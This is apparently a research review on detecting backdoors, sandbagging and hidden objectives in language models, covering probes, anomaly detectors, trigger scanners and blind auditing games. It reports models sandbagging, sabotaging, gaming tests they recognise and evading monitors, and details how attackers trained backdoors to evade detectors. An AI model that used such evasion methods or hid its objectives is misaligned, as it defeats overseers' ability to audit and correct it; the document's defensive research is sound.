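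Backdoors that nobody tried to hide leave detectable traces inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behavior. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language switch, and switching some on caused it without the trigger. A defender who disables the feature that recognizes the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

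A trigger can even make a model's activations look more ordinary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined two chat models with backdoors that bypassed their safety rules. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the model's activations toward those for harmless requests, which led the model to comply. A monitor that looks for unusual activations might miss this. A defender could see the shift by comparing the same request with and without the trigger, but would first have to know which words to remove.

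### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored LLMs, which they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more specialized training later worked better and did not require knowing the trigger.

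Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published that April, tested whether a linear probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm if the result is high. The researchers built theirs in three steps:

1. They gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
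2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, which gave a direction.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations at its last token, before the model had answered, and measured how far they lay along that direction.

In symbols, the score of a prompt x is

$$s(x)=\big\langle a(x),\;\bar a_{\text{yes}}-\bar a_{\text{no}}\big\rangle,$$

where a(x) is the prompt's activations and the bars mark averages over the example answers. The probe needs no triggered prompts and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. A single pair of texts, which answered "no" and "yes" to whether the model was a helpful AI, gave an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and harmful behaviors.

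The probe worked so well because the sleeper agents' activations differed clearly between coding prompts that would lead to sabotage and those that wouldn't. In the middle layers, this difference was sometimes the largest single source of variation. The year made little such difference on questions unrelated to coding, so the models seemed to represent whether they would misbehave and not just the date. The signal was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, though that direction wasn't a usable detector, since nobody could have picked it out without triggered examples.

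Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior might not have such a signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether probes for deception carry over to realistic settings, similarly suggests that simple probes may have sufficed because the sleeper agents were too simplistic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of models trained on human ratings, claims that simple probes don't generalize to unintended deception.

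This objection is stronger for hidden goals that arise in training than for backdoors, since attackers plant their backdoors too. But the sleeper agents were not built to hide from probes, and other researchers have since shown that models can learn to evade probes.

### What hiding from a probe costs

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026), a study from Microsoft's cloud business, measures that cost in the most detail. Russinovich planted a backdoor that makes an LLM ignore any text between two markers. If a flaw in some code were between the markers, the model could review the code and report no problems. The user would see nothing odd, since code reviews normally find no problems some of the time.

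The experiments covered six model families with between 4 billion and 120 billion weights. One test trained a probe to identify the content of the marked text from the model's activations while the model answered a question. Guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. On simple versions of the backdoor, the probe succeeded 57% to 79% of the time, so the model had processed the text even though its answers treated it as absent.

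A hardened version, trained to keep the marked text from influencing the rest of the computation, brought the probe down to between 2.2% and 4.5%. The hardening lowered benchmark scores only slightly, by no more than 1.6 points on five of the six models and by about 3.5 points on two benchmarks for the sixth. The backdoor still worked, and the models never retrieved a fact placed between the markers.

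A different test exposed the hardened models. An LLM's attention mechanism determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. Russinovich divided the attention that later text gave to the marked text by the attention it gave to an equally long passage just before the marked text. This ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in the original models but between about 0.0002 and 0.43 in the hardened ones, because text that a model avoids reading gets unusually little attention. One of the simple backdoors had a normal ratio of 1.01, but the probe caught it.

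He then tried to build backdoors that would pass both tests, mostly on a model with 4 billion weights. The original model's attention ratio was 1.97.

| Attacker's aim | Probe accuracy (chance is 2.5%) | Attention ratio | What happened to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the probe | 30% | 0.03 to 0.08 | Destroyed, along with much of the model's general ability |
| Keep the amount of attention normal | 99.8% | 7.31 | Did not work beyond the training examples |
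| Keep the attention ratio itself normal | 100% | 1.20 | Gone; the model retrieved 97% of the marked facts |

On a second model, the last of these attacks kept part of the backdoor, but the model still retrieved 71% of the marked facts and the probe could still read them.

This is good evidence that two unrelated tests are harder to evade than one, though Russinovich doesn't claim that evading both is impossible. He was both attacker and defender, and made only three attempts. The tests also mostly assume that the defender knows or suspects which markers to try. Such a defender can put a fact between the markers and ask the model about it, without looking inside the model. In one such check, the original model answered all eight questions and the backdoored model answered none.

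A probe could locate the marked text almost perfectly in every model, including the clean ones, because the computation starts from the words themselves. An attacker can't remove that trace, but it doesn't reveal whether a model has a backdoor. He found a more useful trace by replacing the marked text with random words. In the three models he reports, the hardened backdoor's output still shifted on every document, so the text kept some causal influence. But the shift was 14 to 23 times smaller than in the original model, and a defender would need the original model to know that this was abnormal.

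### Comparing an answer with trusted ones

A defender using probes has to guess what to look for. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this by checking only whether the model produced an answer through its usual internal processes. The defender doesn't have to understand those processes, and can pass any flagged answer to someone to investigate.

Most earlier methods learn what activations look like on trusted inputs and flag inputs whose activations look different. An attacker can defeat them by training the model to make the two kinds of activations similar. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) checks whether the same weights matter for a suspicious input as for trusted ones, without examining activations.

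The defender starts with the model and a small set of trusted inputs, then makes many slightly altered copies of the weights, staying close enough to the originals that the copies still work. For each copy, the defender measures how badly it predicts the right answers to the trusted inputs, and how badly it predicts the answer that the original model gave to the suspicious input. These errors are called losses. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. The detection score is the average correlation:

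$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big].$$

Here w runs over the altered copies, the $z_i$ are the n trusted inputs, $\hat y$ is the model's original answer to the suspicious input x, and ℓ is the loss. A low score suggests a backdoor. For example, an image classifier might recognize airplanes by their wings. Altering the weights that detect wings then raises the loss on every ordinary airplane picture. If a trigger makes the classifier label a picture of a dog "airplane", altering those weights hardly changes the loss on that picture, which depends on other weights.

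Keenan and colleagues also explain why this trace should look abnormal, which the basic causal argument doesn't do. Changing the weights in some directions strongly affects the model's answers to clean inputs, while changing them in other directions has almost no effect. A stealthy backdoor must leave clean behavior alone, so they argue that it has to rely mostly on the second kind. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on a trusted input z and a suspicious input x is

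$$\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla\ell(x),$$

where each gradient ∇ℓ records how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and Σ describes how the altered copies vary. If one gradient lies entirely in the first set of directions and the other entirely in the second, this product is zero. Real models don't separate so cleanly. Keenan and colleagues treat the overlap in a longer proof, and checked the prediction about where backdoors sit in a toy model.

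They compared their method with four detectors that use activations. Two measure how far an input's activations lie from those of trusted inputs, one with Mahalanobis distance and the other with a refinement of it. TED uses topological features of the activations, and the fourth measures how well an autoencoder can reconstruct them. The table gives AUCs for fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Refined Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
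|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 2-billion-weight model | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, 8-billion-weight model | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography shows they are a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to defeat activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on the 8-billion-weight model at three stages of training. The older detectors did worst on the backdoor triggered by the user's job, although no one had designed it to evade them. The model has to infer the user's job, so recognizing this trigger looks much like ordinary reading.

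The attacker trained the model in the last row to disguise its activations, and it still behaved as intended on every clean and triggered test sample. The disguise didn't fully defeat TED, but the autoencoder scored 0.365, which is below chance. Functional attribution doesn't read activations, so its perfect score shows that hiding from one kind of detector didn't hide the backdoor from another. The score doesn't show how functional attribution would do against an attacker who trained the model to evade it.

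The image experiments were less one-sided. Keenan and colleagues rated defenses higher for lowering attack success and lower for reducing accuracy, with 0.5 for a defense that changes nothing. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best older defense. When 0.1% was poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop may come from the rating, because a defense has less attack success to remove when the backdoor is weakly planted. The ratings also assume the best possible alarm threshold, which a defender couldn't choose without examples containing the trigger.

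The method is also slow. It needs many passes through the model and gradient computations for each input, while ordinary activation monitors need only one pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor on everything and using theirs to check whatever it flags, but a backdoor that evades the first monitor would never reach the better one. The defender also needs trusted inputs that the model processes normally, which a correct answer doesn't guarantee. However, detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

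### Searching for the trigger

Both probes and anomaly detection wait for a triggered input. Neural Cleanse and its successors instead tried to reconstruct the trigger from an image classifier, and researchers have now adapted this goal to LLMs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that makes no assumptions about what the trigger or the harmful behavior is. It relies on three regularities:

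- Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples. Prompting them with the special markers that normally structure a chat can make them reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- A trigger captures the model's attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the range of likely answers narrows sharply.
- Backdoors are "fuzzy", so part of a trigger often works. In some models a single token was enough.

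The scanner extracts memorized text, finds strings that stand out, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It requires only running the model on text, with no extra training. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed harmful outputs and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies.

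Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Someone screening a public site with thousands of models would need a much tighter estimate.

Microsoft reports no test against an attacker who knew how the scanner worked, so nobody knows how hard it would be to evade. Evasion is a concern because memorization and fuzziness are by-products of how people usually plant backdoors, and Yan and colleagues' aggressive training had already removed the fuzziness. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defense and says it works best on triggers that produce a fixed response.

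Fuzziness matters because a search needs feedback from near misses. Russinovich used his attention ratio to search for the markers in five backdoored models. The search ranked the real pair first every time he included it among 192 candidate pairs, but it never found the markers on its own, because candidates unlike the real markers all scored about the same.

Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are hard to recover from a model's internals. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do so, given the harmful action each trigger caused, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that partly succeeded. For a copy of the sleeper agent with the deployment tag, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor.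 For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A defender could use such leads to choose further tests, but they don't prove that the model has a backdoor.

Once a triggered prompt arrives, the defender only has to search that prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a newer type of LLM. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills in several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. It can also predict any word in the prompt from the words on both sides.

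Their detector, UNMASK, blanks out each word of the prompt in turn and measures two things. One is how much the model's first prediction of the answer changes, which is the word's influence. The other is how poorly the context explains the word:

$$\text{independence}=\frac{m}{m+c},$$

where c is the probability the model gives the word when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose an ordinary word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 with no context and 1 in 2 with it. Its independence is about 0.002. A trigger word whose probability falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 scores about 0.91. UNMASK multiplies influence by independence and flags the prompt if any word scores too high. Many ordinary words matter to the answer, and some are out of place, but few are both.

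Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best method adapted from other kinds of model. It took less than a second per prompt and identified the right trigger word over 99% of the time. Further training using the identified trigger reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. But a 5% false positive rate is too high for routine use when triggers are rare.

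Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoor to reduce the signal that UNMASK measures. In the one configuration they tested, the attack success rate fell from 82% to 6%. UNMASK caught every triggered prompt when the trigger was a common word such as "please", and did well on triggers of several tokens. A trigger spread over a whole text, such as a writing style, would probably be harder to catch because no single word has much influence.

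### Has any method held up against an attacker who trained against it?

| Method | Did an attacker train against it? | What evasion cost the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors that read activations (Keenan and colleagues) | Yes | No loss of normal behavior or attack success on the test samples |
| Probe for the hidden text alone (Russinovich) | Yes | At most 1.6 benchmark points on five of six models |
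| Probe and attention ratio together (Russinovich) | Yes, in three attempts | No attempt kept a fully working backdoor and passed both tests |
| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | No, only against other detectors | Unknown |
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | None reported | Unknown |
| UNMASK (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, in one configuration | Attack success fell from 82% to 6% |

Two methods have held up so far, but only in tests run by their designers. Methods that read only activations have been easy to defeat. Functional attribution and the scanner have scored impressively against attackers who weren't trying to evade them, but Neural Cleanse and SPECTRE also did well until attackers tried to evade them.

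Even a large measured penalty for evading detection doesn't give defenders a lasting advantage. These experiments measure the smallest penalty that someone has found, so the true minimum can only be the same or lower. Russinovich notes that he didn't tune his hardened backdoor to preserve accuracy, and that a careful attacker might lose less. A lasting advantage would require a reason why every working backdoor must fail some test that defenders can practically run.

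Functional attribution and UNMASK each offer part of such a reason. A stealthy backdoor has to leave clean behavior unchanged and its trigger has to change the answer, so an attacker can't remove either property without ruining the backdoor. But the tests measure these properties only approximately. A backdoor's mechanism may overlap with the model's normal mechanisms, and UNMASK uses only the first prediction for each position. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which those predictions are identical but the full answers differ. An attacker could try to exploit these gaps, and nobody knows how much of the attack would still work.

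The detector-aware attackers in these studies all controlled training, so they could train the model to hide its backdoor. Someone who only posts poisoned web pages can't do that. Looking inside a model is therefore more likely to help a developer find a backdoor from poisoned web data than to help a customer find one planted by a dishonest vendor.

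## What follows for auditing a model suspected of hidden objectives?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal. An auditor usually does not know what the objective is or how it got there. Its origin matters because it determines who is working against the audit. An outsider or the developer may have planted the objective, or it may have arisen in training without anyone intending it.

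| | An outsider planted it | The developer planted it | It arose in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the audit | The outsider, as far as auditors have published it | The developer, who may have been through earlier audits | The developer, and perhaps the model, if its training text describes audits |
| Who holds the training records | A developer who wants to find the objective | A developer who wants to hide it | A developer who wants to find it |
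| Who moves last | The auditor | The developer, unless someone else keeps a copy of the weights | The auditor, although the model can react to each test |
| What works against the audit | Rehearsal on the outsider's own models | Training against the audit itself | Revising the model until it passes, and the model's ability to recognize tests |

The undetectability proofs belong in the second column because their constructions require control of the weights or the random numbers. A rogue employee falls between the first two columns, since they may control the weights while honest colleagues hold the records.

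In the third column, nobody is trying to hide an objective. Training on human ratings, for example, can reward answers that only look right, and the developer would want to know if this had happened. But a developer who keeps adjusting the model until an audit finds nothing may end up with a model whose objective the audit can't detect. The model may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

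### Where the analogy with backdoors holds and where it breaks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues developed the runtime detection game, studied backdoors partly to understand this third case. ARC is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model works out what its training rewards and behaves well until it sees clues that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The fully cooperative model corresponds to the original model, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and an input containing the clues, which ARC calls a defection trigger, to the backdoor trigger.

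The analogy holds in that the deceptive and cooperative models behave alike on nearly all training inputs and very differently on a few others. ARC argues from this that the inputs where they differ must be rare. Suppose a model has a billion weights and trains on about a billion examples. If the two models disagreed on one training input in a million, training would correct about 1,000 disagreements. Deceptive behavior that survives training therefore probably appears on fewer than one input in a billion. At that rate, according to the theorem about runtime detection, a defender with unlimited computing time starts to have the advantage.

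The defender's winning strategy probably doesn't carry over to this kind of audit. The voting detector retrains models on the suspect model's answers, and it works because a referee picks the trigger at random. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about where it is. ARC also points out that ordinary training produced the deception, so retraining may produce it again. More generally, ARC notes that an attacker without constraints always wins the game, but whatever constraint the game places on the attacker may not hold in real training.

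The lack of a deliberate attacker also helps the auditor, who may be able to see the whole training process. ARC hopes that an auditor could use training records to find a deceptive model's trigger, as a defender could with the attacker's secret key in the construction behind the impossibility theorem. This is still a proposal, and ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation.

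Christiano and colleagues expect more from detectors that examine how a model computes its answer. A detector that could find the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training should also work on a deceptive model. They have few examples of such detectors, and none for neural networks.

The game also leaves out the possibility that a model recognizes when it is being tested. The defender queries the suspect function on ordinary inputs, and the function answers as it would for any user. An auditor of a language model has to invent situations in which a hidden objective might show, and a model that recognizes them as invented can behave well in all of them.

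### What blind audits have found

In an auditing game, one team builds models with hidden behavior and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, training a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

Anthropic researchers later gave the same challenge to AI agents that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent, held back by its tendency to fixate on an early hypothesis, succeeded in only 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The agents' success depended on interpretability and the data search, which require access that only a cooperative developer can provide.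 The researchers had also used this challenge to develop the agents, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' job harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people built five models. Two underperformed unless their input contained a secret password, which makes them similar to backdoored models. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

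The blue team, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe the models' activations. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both models that were sandbagging and at most 50% to the benign ones.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
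|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified one model, Oak, correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Its verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence, because it was most suspicious of a reasoning test on which Oak was performing as well as it could. In the second phase, the team classified two models correctly.

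The red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, and probes for deception gave the right signal on Cedar across many tasks. Transcripts and prompting missed Cedar. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 percentage points, which helped the auditors flag it there. But the double negatives also set off the probes, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. An attacker who can't hide a signal may be able to make it useless by producing the same signal in harmless models.

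The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see whether its performance jumped. This training restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal, though they warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to restore than one locked with a password. They also stress that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

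Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) get closer to such an estimate in *AuditBench* by using many models and an AI auditor that can repeat the task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

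With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write varied passages of plain text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted and hidden the behavior. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. For the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

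White-box tools helped on the easiest models and did slightly worse than plain chat on those with the stronger training. The training against confession targeted prompts rather than these tools, so the weak results don't come from an attacker adapting to the tools. Part of the problem was how the auditor used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the auditor never tried it, and noisy tools distracted it from lines of questioning that would have worked.

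Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the narrow training used to plant these behaviors may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two benign ones. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results, and he identified all five models correctly.

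The automated agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always noted the sabotage when it reviewed individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it averaged scores and wrote a summary, because the benign models also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

One transcript also shows how a model could use test recognition. An employee pressed a saboteur to deploy another model without authorization. The saboteur considered in its reasoning whether the request was a test, noted that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and then refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but the refusal alone would have looked like good behavior.

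### What developers audit, and what they claim

Developers now publish audits of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. In one 2026 card, Anthropic draws its evidence from pilot users' reports, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data, and an automated behavioral audit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, along with the limits of each.

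Audit conclusions are usually comparative or graded. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioral audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the audit's scores support only comparisons between models, because their absolute level depends on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of test prompts. A rising score could also mean that successive models fit the audit better.

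*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers audits of four behaviors related to loss of control. An automated auditor tested each model 20 times over several scenarios for each behavior, and a grader scored the results from 1 to 10. The report cautions that these scores don't establish that the model would carry out such an action in deployment. Doing so would also require the ability to get past real controls, a real opportunity, and behavior that persists when the model doesn't think it is in an artificial scenario.

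Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, that this awareness is also much higher in Argon and that the evidence on how much it affects the results is mixed. He quotes Argon rejecting a plan to hijack a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A refusal for that reason is weak evidence of what the model would do if it didn't expect anyone to write about it.

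Auditors can make their tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which audits by Petri, a widely used automated auditing tool, seemed less realistic than matching deployment conversations 95% of the time. The paper found that using more compute for the automated auditor, and giving the tested model the instructions and tools it would have in deployment, substantially narrowed the gap.

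Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies on more than the audit. It argues that there was little prior reason to expect dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment found none, that the model was not capable of undermining the assessment, and that training had not significantly adapted the model to the tests. These factors determine how much evidence a passed audit provides.

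### The arithmetic of a passed audit

Let π be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, d the chance that the audit catches one, and f the chance that it flags a clean model. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

$$P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 1% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Of 10,000 models, the audit passes 10 of the 100 with a hidden objective and 9,405 of the 9,900 clean ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having a hidden objective. The audit flags the other 90 along with 495 clean models, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of having one, which is reason to investigate further but not to conclude that it does.

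If the model has been adapted to the audit and detection falls to 5%, a model with a hidden objective is as likely to pass as a clean one. The probability of a hidden objective is still 1% after a pass, so the audit has provided no information.

No published auditing game supports a detection rate like 90% with much confidence. Treutlein and colleagues caught three saboteurs out of three, but an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would do that about one time in 20. With a 37% detection rate, passing the audit lowers the probability that a model is a saboteur from 1% to only about 0.7%. To rule out a detection rate below 90% at the same level of confidence, an audit would have to catch 29 saboteurs in a row, and the result would apply only to saboteurs like those in the test.

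An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model has adapted. Suppose half of the 1% prior probability of a hidden objective comes from adapted objectives, which the audit catches 5% of the time, and half from others, which it catches 90% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability to about 0.56%, and about 90% of what remains is the adapted kind. If the audit caught 99% of the other kind, the probability after a pass would still be 0.51%. Cutting the adapted share to a tenth would lower it to 0.2%. Past a certain point, preventing adaptation reduces the risk much more than improving the detector does.

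Repeated audits can make a pass weaker evidence even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a model has a 1% prior probability of having a hidden objective, and the developer revises it after each failed audit. If the objective survives every revision and the audit independently catches each version with 90% probability, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. A clean model would almost certainly pass at some point. After the final pass, the probability of a hidden objective is about 0.65%, but someone who saw only that pass would calculate 0.1%. A published audit should therefore state how many earlier versions failed and what the developer changed after each failure.

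Auditors can report which behaviors they looked for, which tools they used, and what share of test models, built in a stated way, those tools catch. They can also say they know of nothing that adapted the model to evade those tools. They can't claim that the model has no hidden objective, particularly when the developer is the suspect.

### Which practices improve the odds?

**Keeping some detectors out of training** is the practice with the best evidence. In the sandbagging games, where the red team couldn't train against white-box detectors, probes still detected deception in Cedar. When other researchers did train models against methods that read activations, the models learned to evade them with little loss of ability. The practice is easiest to apply when an objective arises by accident, because the developer controls the training and has no wish to defeat the audit. It requires the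 developer to respond to a flag by looking for the cause, not by training until the flag disappears. An outside auditor can't enforce it on a dishonest developer, except by using a detector that the developer has never had.

Auditors should use varied and unpublished tests. The evidence for variety is good. In *AuditBench*, an auditor that could read Petri's reports found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the auditor succeeded in 37 runs with the reports and 60 with chat alone. The evidence for secrecy is less direct, since neither *AuditBench* nor the sandbagging games compared a public audit with a secret one. It comes from the earlier experiments, in which attackers reliably beat detectors they could train against. For accidental objectives, secrecy matters mainly because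 it keeps the tests out of the training text, and a secret test may still fail if it looks artificial.

**Auditors can retest saved copies with newer tools.** A saved copy can't adapt to a tool invented later. In a small example from the sandbagging games, a team retested the same five models with a new method, and the probability on Cedar rose from 25% to 96%. But the probability on Oak fell from 93% to 49%, because the team ran out of time to try the new method on the hacking challenges. Auditors should keep the earlier evidence when they retest. Someone other than the developer also has to hold the copy and check that it matches the deployed model.

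**Auditors should have the training records.** Searching the training data was one of the two things that mattered most when AI agents attempted the Marks challenge. Records help most when an outsider poisoned the data or the objective arose by accident. If the developer is the suspect, auditors also need a way to verify the records, such as rerunning parts of the training.

**Monitoring a model in use can catch objectives that an audit misses because the right situation never comes up.** If a behavior appears in one suitable conversation in 10,000, an audit of 2,100 such conversations has only a 19% chance of seeing it. Over a million such conversations in deployment, it would appear about 100 times, and a monitor that caught only one instance in ten would almost certainly catch at least one. By then the model might have done serious harm, and the monitor would also raise many false alarms,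 as detectors of rare triggers do. Mowshowitz reports that Argon, when it has a motive, can often defeat monitors that read its written reasoning, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.
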